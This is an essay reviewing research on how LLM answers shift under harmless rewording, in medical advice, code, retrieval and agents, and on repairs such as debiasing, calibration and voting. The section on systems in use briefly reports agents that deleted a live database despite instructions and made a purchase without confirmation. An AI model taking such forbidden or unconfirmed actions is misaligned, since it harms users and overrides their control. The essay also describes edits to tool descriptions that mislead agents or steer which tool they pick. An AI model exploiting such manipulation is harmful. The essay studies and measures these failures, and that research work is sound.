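Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, in *The Medium is the Message* (2025), altered patients' messages in nine ways. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, changed the text to capitals or lower case, made the tone uncertain or "colorful", and swapped or removed the patient's gender. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They excluded cases where gender was medically relevant.

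Four models answered each version three times. Another LLM, Llama 3 8B, read the replies and recorded whether they told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other resource. The researchers also measured how often this advice differed between repeated runs of the original message, and subtracted that from their results. These are the remaining changes in advice, in percentage points:

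| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 |

The comparison with repeated runs accounts for chance, but the second model may still cause some of the changes, because it could interpret two equivalent replies differently. A real system that uses one LLM to process another's replies would have the same weakness.

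Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, but typos raised the rate of wrong advice to stay at home by 1.8 percentage points, and a colorful tone raised it by 5.9. Other advice must have improved enough to offset these errors in the average.

The researchers also asked the models for diagnoses, using 1,333 case descriptions written for clinicians' exams or by dermatologists. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the models read the altered description and by 7.6 when they learned the facts in a conversation with a simulated patient. These two drops are nearly the same, although the paper concludes that conversation amplifies the problem. Each of the seven changes tested on these cases, from typos to removing gender, lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The changes were very different but had similar effects, which suggests that something common to all the altered runs may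 have contributed.

A later study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), added a comparison with doctors. It collected 7,356 judgments from ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of three physicians on the original version. On original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. A colorful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points.

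Some rewrites may have changed the medical picture, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. The table shows the average change in accuracy after changes of tone or gender, in percentage points:

| | Overall | Test or referral | See a clinician | Manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
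| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.6 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 | −15.6 | −16.3 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 | −19.5 | −12.5 | −0.7 |

The last figure for DeepSeek-R1 is probably a misprint for −10.7, which would match the overall figure.

The physicians' views were stable partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. If the majority view has to stay the same, individual physicians have little room to change theirs. The differences between models are more informative. Two models of about the same size lost 13.0 and 1.3 points, so large losses are not inevitable, although MedGemma also started with the lowest accuracy.

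The errors went in opposite directions in the two studies. In the 2025 study, altered messages led to more advice to stay at home. In the 2026 study, they increased the models' tendency to recommend unnecessary care. The studies used different models and different sets of cases, which may explain the conflict. If the direction depends on the model, a clinic could not correct for it with one fixed adjustment, such as always making the advice more cautious.

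### Code generation

Software that writes code has an advantage over software that gives medical advice, because a program can run and test the code. Two pieces of code may also look different but do the same thing, so a changed reply often makes no practical difference.

Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measure robustness by finding the smallest change in a task description that makes a model produce wrong code, then averaging the size of that change over many tasks. A larger average means a more robust model. They tested Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B, all old models by late 2026. Robustness was lower for complex tasks and for advanced topics, such as data structures and multi-threading, in which several parts of a program run at once. One possible reason is that a model has smaller margins on tasks it finds difficult.

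The average size of the smallest harmful change can be misleading. Suppose one model fails on every task once three words are changed, while another fails on half its tasks after one changed word and on the rest only after nine. The second model seems more robust because its average is five words rather than three, yet changing a single word can make it fail on half its tasks. The smallest harmful change is also the worst case for each task, and other changes of the same size may do no harm.

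Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson of Imperial College London studied a related kind of consistency in *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. They wrote 60 templates for programming questions, such as adding up the even numbers between two positions in a list, and filled in different values. This tests whether a model that can solve a problem for positions 1 to 8 can also solve it for 100 to 200. It differs from a test of harmless rewording because the questions have different right answers.

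The researchers collected 1.32 million responses from 22 models and gave each model three scores. Accuracy is the share of all responses that are correct. Correctness potential is the share of questions with at least one correct response, and consistent correctness is the share with only correct responses. If a model answers three questions five times each and gets five, three and zero right, its scores are 53%, 67% and 33%.

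Which score matters depends on how the surrounding software uses the model's responses. Suppose each response to a question has an independent 60% chance of being correct. A program that can generate five responses and reliably recognise a correct one succeeds 99% of the time. A program that uses five responses in a row without checking them gets all five right only 8% of the time.

All 22 models had notable weaknesses, and many solved only some versions of a question. Setting the temperature to zero made some models more consistent but did little to improve accuracy. The researchers could reliably detect wrong code because they had a correct solution to every question and compared its output with that of the model's code on random inputs. A working system rarely has a correct solution to compare against, so its tests will miss some errors.

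### Retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Rewording the question can affect the answer through both the search and the model.

Suppose the search returns the five highest-scoring passages, and only the fifth, which scores 0.71, contains the answer. The sixth passage scores 0.70. A typo that lowers the fifth passage's score by 0.02 relative to the sixth's removes the answer from the prompt. If three of the top five passages contained the answer, the same typo would probably do no harm.

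Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, combined four search methods with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested the resulting 12 systems on general and biomedical questions. They made each question more formal, more ambiguous or wordier, or added typos to 10% or 25% of its words, with five versions for each type of change. Ambiguous versions can change the meaning, for instance by replacing "rapper" with "artist", so a different answer may be reasonable.

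The researchers first tested the parts of the RAG system separately. Typos sharply lowered the models' scores when they had to answer from memory. When the models were also given the right documents, their scores mostly recovered, particularly at the 10% typo rate. The documents probably make up for information that a misspelt question obscures. A model that seems fragile when tested without documents can therefore be fairly robust to typos inside a RAG system.

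That benefit depends on finding the right documents. Search methods that match words handled typos better than those that compare vectors, but handled wordy questions worse. For example, a question about the date of the Cannes film festival became a long sentence about cinema, industry professionals and the south of France, so a method that matches words may return documents on those subjects instead. *QE-RAG* (2025) also reports that typing errors lowered the performance of existing RAG methods on six datasets.

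*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates the effect of the search from that of the model in a system that answered several paraphrases of the same question. When the system searched for documents separately for each paraphrase, the answers scored 53.0% and 77.8% on two measures of agreement. When it used the same documents for every paraphrase, the scores rose to 67.3% and 88.5%. Differences in the documents therefore accounted for about 30% of the disagreement on the first measure and nearly half on the second.

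### Agents and their tools

An agent is a system in which an LLM works through a task in several steps and calls tools, such as a web browser or a booking system. Its instructions and the descriptions of its tools are both text, so rewording either can change what it does.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks were 165 general assistant tasks from a test called GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers used five paraphrases of each instruction. In separate tests, they made tools fail 20% of the time, or changed the names and data formats that the tools used. They define robustness to paraphrases as

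R = min(accuracy with paraphrases / accuracy with the original wording, 1)

Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed. Their scores varied much more when instructions were paraphrased, though the newest models generally did slightly better. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that the agents handled real technical faults better than a change of wording. A likely explanation is that a failed tool returns an error message, so the agent can try again, whereas a misunderstood instruction produces no error message.

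Like total accuracy, this measure misses changes that cancel out. Chance also affects it, because agents often succeeded on one run and failed on the next with the same instruction.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) supports the explanation about error messages. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, replacing a tool's description lowered the success rate more than removing a real tool or adding a fake one, each of which lowered it by only about five percentage points. In one test, the new description falsely claimed that a file reader could open only certain types of file. The paper explains that a false description causes no error when the agent calls the tool, while a missing tool is easy to notice or work around. The new descriptions gave the agent false information, so they were not harmless changes.

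Harmless rewording can have a similar effect. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes an agent that had to use a tool called OrganizationMembers. The researchers paraphrased the tool's description and checked that a person would understand it the same way. The agent took the new version to mean that it could not filter the results afterwards, and gave up. This single case shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are.

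A tool's description can also influence whether an agent chooses it. According to *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B use the tool up to ten times as often. The researchers were looking for effective edits, so this result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary rewording. Also, if two tools do the same job equally well, switching between them does no harm.

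When an agent acts repeatedly, each action changes the situation it faces next. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues studied such an agent in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*. In simulated highway driving, an LLM chose at each moment to change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Its actions changed when the details in the prompt were reordered, even though the meaning stayed the same. They also changed when sensor readings were removed or noise was added, which did alter the meaning.

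A change in a model's action can be harmless. If a car can safely pass on the left or the right, a model that switches between the two is inconsistent but causes no crash. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore measured how varied the model's actions were separately from how badly they turned out in the simulation. A test of the model alone can measure only how varied its actions are.

### Evidence from systems in use

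Nearly all of these results come from laboratory tests rather than systems in everyday use. Rabanser and colleagues mention three well-known incidents: Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These incidents show that deployed systems fail in serious ways, but the paper does not attribute any of them to a harmless change of wording.

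They also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. That category covers invented facts, other inaccuracies and the work of checking answers. The study does not show how many people had trouble with reworded prompts, and it was not a survey of developers.

Two other sources come closer to showing failures in real use. *AgentRobustBench* links the agent that gave up to issue 16757 in LlamaIndex, a library for building LLM applications, which suggests that developers encounter the problem outside the laboratory. *QUIVER* applied its method to two production systems at companies, one of which can revise its plan up to five times before it answers. Measuring how changes spread through a production system is more realistic than testing a model on exam questions, but it is still an experiment, not a record of failures that users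 experienced.

None of these sources reports how often harmless changes cause failures in normal use. A company could estimate this by sampling real requests, running each one and a reworded version through the whole system several times, and comparing the final outcomes.

### Predicting system failures from tests of the model

Sensitivity measured on the model alone is a poor predictor of how often a whole system fails. Perçin and colleagues tested this directly by calculating, for each altered question, how much the score changed for the search, for the model alone and for the complete system. They then measured how closely these changes went together, using a correlation that is 0 when there is no linear relationship and 1 when it is perfect. These are the ranges over the five types of change, for a system that used Llama 3.1 8B:

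| Part tested alone | General questions | Biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.27 to 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Model answering from memory | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Model with the right documents | 0.03 to 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.35 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.40, means that changes in one part account for only about 16% of the variation in the whole system. The search mattered most for general questions and for biomedical questions with typos. The model mattered most for biomedical questions changed in other ways.

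These correlations may understate the relationship somewhat, because the researchers scored each answer as right or wrong depending on whether it contained the expected phrase. This method misses changes too small to reverse the score. The correlations still show that a developer cannot test only the model and assume that the rest of the system will behave similarly.

People are also part of the system, and Xia, Zhu and colleagues count human and organisational processes among the places where early errors can spread (*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, 2026). A randomised trial shows how much difference users can make. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3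 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. In conversations with participants, they did so in only 66% to 73% of cases, often because participants left out important symptoms. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, partly because participants did not always adopt a correct suggestion. The control group did better. Results with real users were largely unrelated to results on medical exam questions and only weakly related to results with simulated users.

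The trial measured overall performance, not sensitivity to wording, and leaving out a symptom changes the meaning of a message. But it includes one pair of conversations in which two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether the wording or chance caused the difference.

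Testing the model alone becomes a less useful guide to a system's behavior as the system adds more searches, tools, checks and people. A program that only makes one call, reads a label and shows it to the user will fail about as often as the model does, provided its parser can read the reply.

Researchers may be able to do better by measuring every part and combining the results. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) estimates how strongly each step passes on changes in its input, then follows them through the steps that the program ran. In outline,

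x = s + W·x

where x lists the changes in every step's output, s is the part that comes directly from the altered input, and W describes how changes pass from one step to the next.

Suppose a summariser halves any change in the user's request, and a planner, which reads both the request and the summary, triples any change in either. If the request changes by 1, the summary changes by 0.5, and the planner's output changes by 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5. Testing the planner with the request alone would show a change of only 3.

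This calculation assumes that a change twice as large has twice the effect, which is not true at a threshold. A fraud score that drops from 0.71 to 0.69 crosses the threshold and changes what the bank does, but a larger drop from 0.95 to 0.80 does not. Predicting these failures also requires knowing how often real inputs are close to the threshold.

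## Attempts to reduce sensitivity, and what they show about its cause

If an explanation of prompt sensitivity is right, removing the supposed cause should make a model's answers steadier. Attempted fixes therefore test explanations, but imperfectly. A fix can reduce sensitivity without removing its cause, and a fix based on the right explanation can fail because it was poorly implemented.

Researchers have tested most of these repairs on random perturbations or human-written templates, so the results describe typical behaviour and may not hold in the worst case. In the experiments on handwritten digits, training a network on random noise gave it almost no protection against a deliberate attack.

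### Subtracting the average shift

Zhou and colleagues found that harmless changes to a prompt shift many of a model's internal features in a consistent direction. To correct for this, they estimate the shift and subtract it, a method called debiasing. The simplest version subtracts a constant b from the score of a possible answer.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero, and two questions score 1.0 and −1.0. If typos lower both scores by 1.5, the first answer becomes wrong, and adding 1.5 to every score corrects it. If typos instead lower the first score by 1.5 and raise the second by 1.5, both answers become wrong. Adding the same constant to both scores cannot correct both answers, because any constant that raises the first score above zero also raises the second, which is already above zero.

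Subtracting a constant vector would also fail if every perturbation moved the vectors in an unrelated direction. Suppose 200 perturbations each move a vector by a distance of 1, all at right angles. Their average has a length of 1/√200, or about 0.07, and subtracting it still leaves each vector about 0.997 from where it started. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so subtracting a constant should achieve almost nothing if perturbations move vectors in random directions.

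Zhou and colleagues tested the base versions of Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B on classification tasks that perturbations were known to make harder. For each task, they made 200 random perturbations of each of 200 examples. Some changed the prompt's format, and others added typos, markup or deceptive Unicode characters to the text.

On their example task, they found a useful constant for only two of the six combinations of model and type of change. For Llama with format changes, the constant raised accuracy on altered prompts by 11.1 percentage points but lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts by 10.1 points. For Olmo with text changes, it raised accuracy on altered prompts by 7.8 points and on unaltered prompts by 2.7 points.

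A more flexible version predicts the shift from the altered prompt's own internal vector x:

b(x) = w · x + β

Linear regression finds w and β by comparing altered prompts with the originals, so this version needs no right answers. On the same task, it raised accuracy on altered prompts in five of the six combinations, by 4.9 to 16.9 points, but lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts in all six. These are the averages over all the tasks, in percent:

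| Model | Type of change | Accuracy lost to the change | Share of the loss recovered | Effect on unaltered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Format | 26.2 | 20.1 | −4.9 |
| Olmo | Format | 16.7 | 67.8 | −3.7 |
| Qwen | Format | 17.9 | 93.4 | −2.9 |
| Llama | Text | 21.3 | 66.4 | −16.4 |
| Olmo | Text | 26.9 | 51.1 | −12.8 |
| Qwen | Text | 2.8 | 55.2 | −1.1 |

The share recovered for Llama averages 20.1% but varies greatly between tasks, with a standard deviation of 96.6. This may be partly because the measure exaggerates small failures. If a change lowers the score by two points and the correction lowers it by two more, the share recovered is −100%.

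Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how many prompts contain such changes. For Olmo with text changes, it regains about 14% on altered prompts and loses about 13% on the rest. A rough estimate from these averages is that it helps overall only if nearly half of all prompts are altered. The same estimate for Qwen with format changes is about 15% of prompts. Zhou and colleagues also describe a penalty that limits the damage to unaltered prompts, and some settings of it prevented the damage entirely on the example task.

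Zhou and colleagues tested the correction on formats that were not used to fit it, but they fitted and tested it only on format changes. It might not help with typos.

They also tried correcting Qwen's internal vectors on four tests that require a written answer, changing only the few directions in which text changes moved the vectors most consistently. This recovered 63% to 123% of the lost performance in two early layers, but made the losses 31% to 126% larger in a late layer. Liu and Chu's steering test had the opposite pattern, in which replacing vectors in later layers removed more of the difference between two prompts. But Liu and Chu inserted the other prompt's actual vector, while debiasing has to predict the original vector from the altered one, which may become harder as more layers process the change.

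These results are good evidence that harmless changes cause systematic shifts, since a correction along a few directions could not undo many unrelated shifts. The correction probably also helped in some other way, for example by encouraging answers in the expected form, because a recovery above 100% means that altered prompts did better after the correction than the original prompts did before it.

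### Training for consistency

Another repair trains a model to give the same answer to equivalent prompts. A method called PPCL adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = error on wording 1 + error on wording 2 + λ·JS(p, q)

Here p and q are the model's probabilities under the two wordings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they become more different. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 90% under one wording and 50% under the other, the divergence is about 0.10. The divergence is zero whether both probabilities are 90% or both are 5%, so only the two error terms push the model towards the right answer.

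Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared PPCL with simply training on varied templates. They also tested CoIN, which pulls together the internal vectors of two wordings of the same question and pushes apart those of different questions that share a template. They trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of task.

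Both methods at least partly achieved their immediate aims in training, but the effect mostly did not carry over. On the training tasks, PPCL gave both Llama models the lowest divergence of any method. On the new tasks this advantage disappeared, and for Llama 3.2 1B PPCL did worse than every other method that used several templates. CoIN separated different questions very well when the right answer was attached to the prompt, but hardly better than other methods when the answer was missing, as it is from a user's prompt.

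Training on varied templates alone usually did as well or better. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the right answer, it raised the worst template's score from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, mixing all the templates lowered the worst score from 0.519 to 0.458. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance. The experiments took about 2,800 GPU hours, but a model trained this way needs no extra calls afterwards.

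In the related master's thesis, Sadrieh proposes that different wordings interfere with one another during training. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings of a question implied changes in opposite directions. That is less than the roughly 94% expected if the directions for five wordings were random.

Removing the conflict gives better evidence. Sadrieh modified the training so that each weight is updated using only the wordings that agree with the prevailing direction. This nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same question in the two small models, but gave no such advantage in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them, and suspects that LoRA is the reason. But the LoRA models were also the larger ones, so the experiment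 cannot separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size.

More consistent answers were not always better. Sadrieh looked at six questions on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially inconsistent. After the modified training, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

### Keeping the parts of a summary stable

A summary can stay almost the same overall but change a crucial number or name. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, therefore split each summary into segments and penalise the ones that drift most. Their loss combines the average drift with a smooth version of the maximum:

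(1/U)·Σ d_u + (1/β)·ln Σ exp(β·d_u)

Here d_u is the drift of segment u, U is the number of segments, and β sets how strongly the worst segment counts. If three segments drift by 0.1 and one by 0.9, the average is 0.3, but with β = 10 the second term is about 0.9. Another penalty keeps the LoRA additions small.

They compared this method with two existing ones, R3F and SMART, on source articles changed in three ways: typos with deleted words, synonyms, and paraphrases. For one model on news summaries, they report that these changes lowered the score by an average of 0.12% with their method, 81% less than with SMART. But the published losses for the three types of change average 0.26%, which is about 60% less than with SMART. The 0.12% figure would follow if two of the types slightly raised the score and those gains were subtracted from the loss for the third.

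The benefit was clearest for paraphrases. For Mistral 7B on biomedical articles, paraphrasing changed the score by 9.0% with this method and 22.2% with SMART. However, the summaries of the original and altered articles were less similar in meaning than with SMART. Models trained with the method on one dataset also did better than the alternatives on another, though the types of input change were the same. Li and colleagues did not test the segment loss and the LoRA penalty separately, so either could be responsible for the gains.

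Their overall measure of risk combines the difference in meaning between the two summaries, the change in score and the number of edited words. As with other measures of consistency, a model that wrote the same summary for every article would score perfectly, so a model with a low risk may still make too little use of the article.

### Five repairs on the same tasks

Methods for reducing sensitivity are hard to compare across papers because the papers use different tasks and baselines. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on the same 52 tasks, using eight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, they drew ten prompt formats and measured the gap in performance between the best and worst. The baseline was a prompt with two solved examples.

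Batch calibration did best. It averages the log probability the model gives each answer over a batch of inputs, then subtracts this average from the answer's log probability for each input. If one format makes the model favour "positive" for every text, the subtraction removes that preference. Batch calibration significantly narrowed the gap in six of the eight models and raised accuracy in all eight, with almost no extra computation.

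Batch calibration's success seems to conflict with the limited success of debiasing with constants. The results probably differ because batch calibration finds a separate constant for each format, whereas Zhou and colleagues looked for one that suits all formats. Each format may shift the scores in its own consistent direction.

Batch calibration can also remove real information. If 90% of messages are harmless, a model should give "harmless" a high average score, and subtracting that average pulls its answers towards an even split. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the examples, batch calibration dropped from above the baseline to below it in their overall ranking.

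Fine-tuning with varied formats, using LoRA, made the eight models much more accurate, but it narrowed the gap in only one, left it about the same in six and widened it in one. Adding a consistency penalty like PPCL's gave larger gaps and lower accuracy than varied formats alone. New combinations of familiar format elements made little difference, but fine-tuning on data from another domain reduced accuracy below the baseline.

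Sadrieh and Štefánik's results for varied templates are more favourable partly because they used a different baseline, a model fine-tuned on one template per dataset. Their largest gains came from small models in which they trained all the weights.

Seleznyov and colleagues also compared two ways of reading an answer. The standard deviation across formats was about 16 percentage points when Gemma 2 9B wrote its answer, but about 1.5 points when they took the listed option with the highest probability. *Flaw or Artifact?* found the reverse, perhaps because it used an LLM to judge written replies by meaning, while Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match. Seleznyov and colleagues also included solved examples in their prompts, which probably made the option probabilities more reliable. In both studies, changing how the program reads the answer removed most of the variation for a Gemma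 2 model, without changing the model.

### Several prompts and a vote

A developer who cannot change the model can ask it the same question in several formats and combine the answers. Averaging the probabilities narrowed the gap in four of the eight models but reduced accuracy, because a single bad format could distort the average. A majority vote is less easily distorted by one bad format and does not require the probabilities.

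On ten tasks, voting reduced the average gap between formats from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1, and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each. Both models are old by late 2026, but even without voting they were much steadier than Llama 3.1 8B, which had a gap of 16.1 points.

A majority vote across formats makes the model's usual answer more common, whether or not it is right. If formats succeed independently, voting across five of them raises accuracy from 80% to 94% on a question the model usually gets right, but lowers it from 40% to 32% on one it usually gets wrong. It also takes five model calls instead of one. Asking the model to reason first takes one call, but in *Brittlebench* it reduced the loss of accuracy by only about 15%.

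Randomised smoothing turns voting into a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced a version in 2019 that adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each coordinate, and the winner of two labels has a share p of the votes, no change shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64.

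A version for text hides random words in each copy of a message. If a message has 50 words and each copy shows ten of them, a replaced word appears in 20% of the copies, so it can change at most 20% of the votes. A right label that starts with 75% of the votes keeps at least 55% and wins. But if an attacker replaces two words, about 36% of the copies contain at least one, and the right label is no longer guaranteed to win.

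This defends against adversarial perturbations because it covers every possible replacement, however the attacker finds it. But the software has to estimate the share of votes from a sample, and confirming that a label with 75% of the sampled votes truly has more than the required 70% takes a few hundred model calls. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. As Zhou and colleagues point out, it can only perform as well as the model does on the altered copies, and a copy with four fifths of its words hidden may no longer contain the evidence for the label.

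Self-denoising tries to solve this problem by having the model repair the copies before it classifies them. Zhou and colleagues write that it can improve accuracy but requires a lot of computation. If every copy needs a separate repair, the number of calls doubles. Ordinary software could instead clean the user's text once, with one extra model call or a spelling checker. That would help with typos but not with paraphrases, and a wrong correction could do more harm than the typo, for example by replacing a rare drug name with a common one.

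### When a difference should matter

Kumar and Mishra (2025) warn in *Robustness in Large Language Models* that enforcing consistency too rigidly could make a model less able to adapt to new inputs. The guarantee from smoothing can have this effect. If no single replacement can change the label, then replacing "boosting" with "dampening" in a report about investor optimism cannot change it, although it should.

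Too strong a consistency penalty can also make a model worse at its task. When Sadrieh and Štefánik raised the penalty's strength, λ, from 1 to 100 for Qwen3 0.6B, the average score fell from 0.51 to 0.35 and the worst template's score fell from 0.36 to 0.11. The gap between the best and worst templates grew, so the model did not become more consistent on new tasks.

Accuracy on unaltered prompts only partly checks for this problem. A better test would pair each harmless rewording with an equally small edit that reverses the right answer, such as changing "may terminate" to "must terminate" in a contract. After a good repair, the model would keep its answer for the rewording and change it for the edit. CoIN's training does something similar by separating different questions that share a template, but none of these comparisons measured how a repair affects such pairs.

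### Which explanations the repairs favour

Debiasing and batch calibration estimate a consistent shift and subtract it. Sensitivity often falls as a result, which supports the explanation that systematic shifts cause it. The evidence is strongest for format changes. Typos differ from one message to the next, and correcting for them usually reduced accuracy on unaltered prompts more than correcting for format changes did.

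Another experiment suggests that learning a task well can be enough to make a model less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to produce random samples from a distribution described in the prompt. Every training prompt used the same template, yet after training all 12 models varied less across four versions of the prompt. Their errors were also smaller overall, which left less room for variation. The smallest Qwen models still had trouble with a version in JSON format.

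This fits the explanation based on small margins, which should be rarer in a model that has learned its task well. Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, found a similar pattern across 132,000 prompt variants, where higher average performance went with lower variance. Some of this is automatic when answers are scored right or wrong, because the maximum possible variance falls from 0.25 at an average accuracy of 50% to 0.0475 at 95%.

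Llama, Qwen and Gemma models keep the same number of dimensions after debiasing, calibration or fine-tuning, but their sensitivity often changes substantially. High dimension therefore does not make frequent failures under harmless changes unavoidable, though it could still contribute to them in combination with small margins or certain kinds of training.

The repairs are much weaker evidence about adversarial perturbations, where the mathematical argument from high dimension is strongest. A useful next experiment would run a search such as ABS on the same model before and after debiasing, with the same number of queries. If the search succeeded about as often both times, systematic shifts would explain ordinary failures but not adversarial ones.
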